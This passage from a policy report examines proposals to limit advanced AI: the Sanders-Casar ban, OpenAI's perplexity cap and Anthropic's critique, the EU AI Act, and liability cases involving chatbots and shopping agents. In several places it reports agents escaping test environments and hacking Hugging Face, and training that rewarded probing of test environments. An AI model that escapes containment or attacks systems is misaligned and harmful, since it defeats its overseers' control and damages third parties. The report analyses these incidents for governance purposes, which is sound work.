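The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even inside a company. One trait is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, which is close to what this report means by acting. But the first on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI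 research, which an oracle could have without any tools if researchers asked it for better training methods and then tried them.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the sponsors describe today's models as able to do both things, so the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors may not see this as a flaw, since they also want to pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. But the wording matters because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, as Reason points out, apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

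Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports such an agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which means AI that builds better AI. This narrower bill would still not separate answering from acting, because it would allow an agent that books flights but might ban an oracle that designs its own successor.

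The British government has asked for less than limiting AI to answering questions. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. An agent with a stop button and a supervisor could satisfy a principle like this. Unless the compact defines oversight more closely, the agent could do so even if its supervisor approved everything without reading it.

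### A limit on how well a model predicts

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They present this as a way to keep building smarter AI without giving up human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

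They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing a coin toss each time. With a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, perplexity is the exponential of −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ. Researchers call this exponent the loss, and a lower loss is better.

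OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea about a week earlier. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes his prediction in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of roughly 2 if the logarithm is natural. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well by then. He wants companies to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

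Companies measure perplexity before they train a model to chat or use tools, so a limit on perplexity would apply to oracles and agents alike. It would restrict pretraining but not the later training that, according to Bengio and colleagues, makes models goal-directed, which is the wrong stage to restrict for anyone who wants capable oracles without goals. LawZero's Scientist AI, which is meant to become capable through prediction, might reach such a limit before an agent did.

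Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. As 凤凰网 reports, his figures show the size of the omission:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
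| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 and GPT-4o had roughly the same loss, so most of the 22-point gap between them probably came from later training.

Kaplan's more serious worry is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Such a limit could therefore produce more of the systems that are hardest to control. Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This fits what happened at OpenAI, where training had reinforced attempts to probe the test environment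 before the attack on Hugging Face.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under the limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as it has at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the frontier gained ten points a year, models held at the limit would still gain about five. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies exactly to the leading companies' models. Those models would probably improve faster, because a limit would give the companies a reason to move staff and computers to the later stage.

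The measure is also easy to cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter "Z". Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Even honest scores are hard to compare when models split words into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would seem closer to any limit set per token. Auditors can fix this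 by scoring every model per word or per character on the same text.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as a starting point that companies could amend. Their main reservation is that research would continue while the limit held, so unused methods would accumulate, and a company that broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the methods, could apply them all at once. They also think that later training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

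Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he himself named progress outside pretraining as a weakness. Kaplan would add three measurements: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Neither proposal has an enforcer. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

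Limiting reinforcement learning instead would come closer to allowing oracles while holding back agents. But reinforcement learning is also used to train models to solve science problems and, as Kaplan notes, to be honest and harmless, so a simple cap on it would remove some safety training.

### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act already applies to both chatbots and agents, because its definition of an AI system sets no minimum level of autonomy. The definition covers machines that operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and infer how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

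Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may consider a general-purpose model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk, a finding that brings extra duties. Systems for high-risk uses such as hiring must be designed so that a person can oversee them, override their output and stop them. These rules make a system's ability to act a reason for more scrutiny, but they do not forbid it.

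An older European rule, in the General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer to a line between advising and deciding. It generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. SCHUFA supplied only the score and the lender made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A rule that allowed AI only to answer questions would have the same problem, because an answer that everybody follows works much like a decision.

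The Act's first major test may concern agents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

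The companies may have a defence. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that term refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and these companies had meant their agents to stay inside one.

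The Commission, for its part, can argue that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use, and that this duty would mean little if it didn't apply inside the lab. But the duty applies to models that a provider has put on the market, so the outcome may depend on which models were running. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest for the most capable systems, because companies test those internally before anyone else can use them.

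### Paying for a false answer and for an unwanted act

Courts have found false answers fairly easy to deal with. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

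In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of it was less reliable than another. The decision does not bind other courts, but it applies ordinary law on careless statements, treating the chatbot's answer like a statement in a brochure.

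Liability for a careless statement requires that somebody relied on it. When an agent acts, there may be no reader to rely on anything, and the first question is whether the agent had permission. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon complained that Comet did so without Amazon's consent while passing itself off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should be able to do whatever the customer can.

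In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a temporary order barring Perplexity's Comet from customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold. Amazon has commercial reasons to keep rival agents out, since it sells ads shown to people browsing its site and has its own shopping assistant. If its argument prevails, though, any website with a login could decide whether agents may act there, as United Airlines has tried to do with bookings.

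Neither case settles who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, written in 1999 and adopted by nearly every US state, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. So the traveller whose agent bought a $340 ticket would probably have to pay for it. She could try to recover the money from the company that sold her the agent, but she would have to show that the product was defective or that the company had promised something better, and the company's terms of use may exclude both claims.

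### Would a rule against acting hold?

If a country allowed companies to sell advanced AI only as a system that answers questions, a customer could still turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold. The seller could forbid this and look for signs such as thousands of requests an hour, each containing the output of the last. If the customer had downloaded an open model, no seller would be monitoring its use, and the customer could also train the model further to make it better at using tools.

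An international agreement would be even harder to verify. Training a very large model takes a data centre, which inspectors can visit and whose power use they can measure. There is no comparable physical evidence when someone connects a finished model to tools, because this takes only ordinary software. Inspectors could therefore verify a limit on the size of models more easily than a limit on what models may do, although the size of a training run is becoming a poor guide to capability.

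Companies also gain an advantage over rivals by breaking such a rule, because their agents can act without waiting for staff to carry out each step. The rule would matter most for more capable models, but the temptation to break it also grows as models improve.

Limits on what agents can access are easier to enforce than limits on what kinds of models are allowed. An agent that spends money needs a payment method, and one that cancels a flight needs an airline account. Banks could issue separate cards for agents with low limits. Websites could require agents to identify themselves, which would have removed part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Airlines could ask passengers to confirm every cancellation, which would have let the traveller keep her return seat. These checks work even for an open model running on a personal computer, because the bank or the airline applies them.

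They do much less against an agent that breaks in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not use accounts that anyone had given them. A bank or an airline also cannot stop a model from giving its reader a dangerous answer, such as a method for breaking cryptography.

Companies could apply a version of the rule to themselves by letting older models act and limiting each new one to answering questions until they understood it better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something related. According to 凤凰网, he wants companies to wait for a period after training a new model before using internal models that could advance the frontier to develop stronger AI. A company would give up less by accepting a delay like this than by abandoning agents. But outsiders would have trouble confirming that the company had kept its word, because the models would run on its own computers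 and its own staff would decide what to connect them to.
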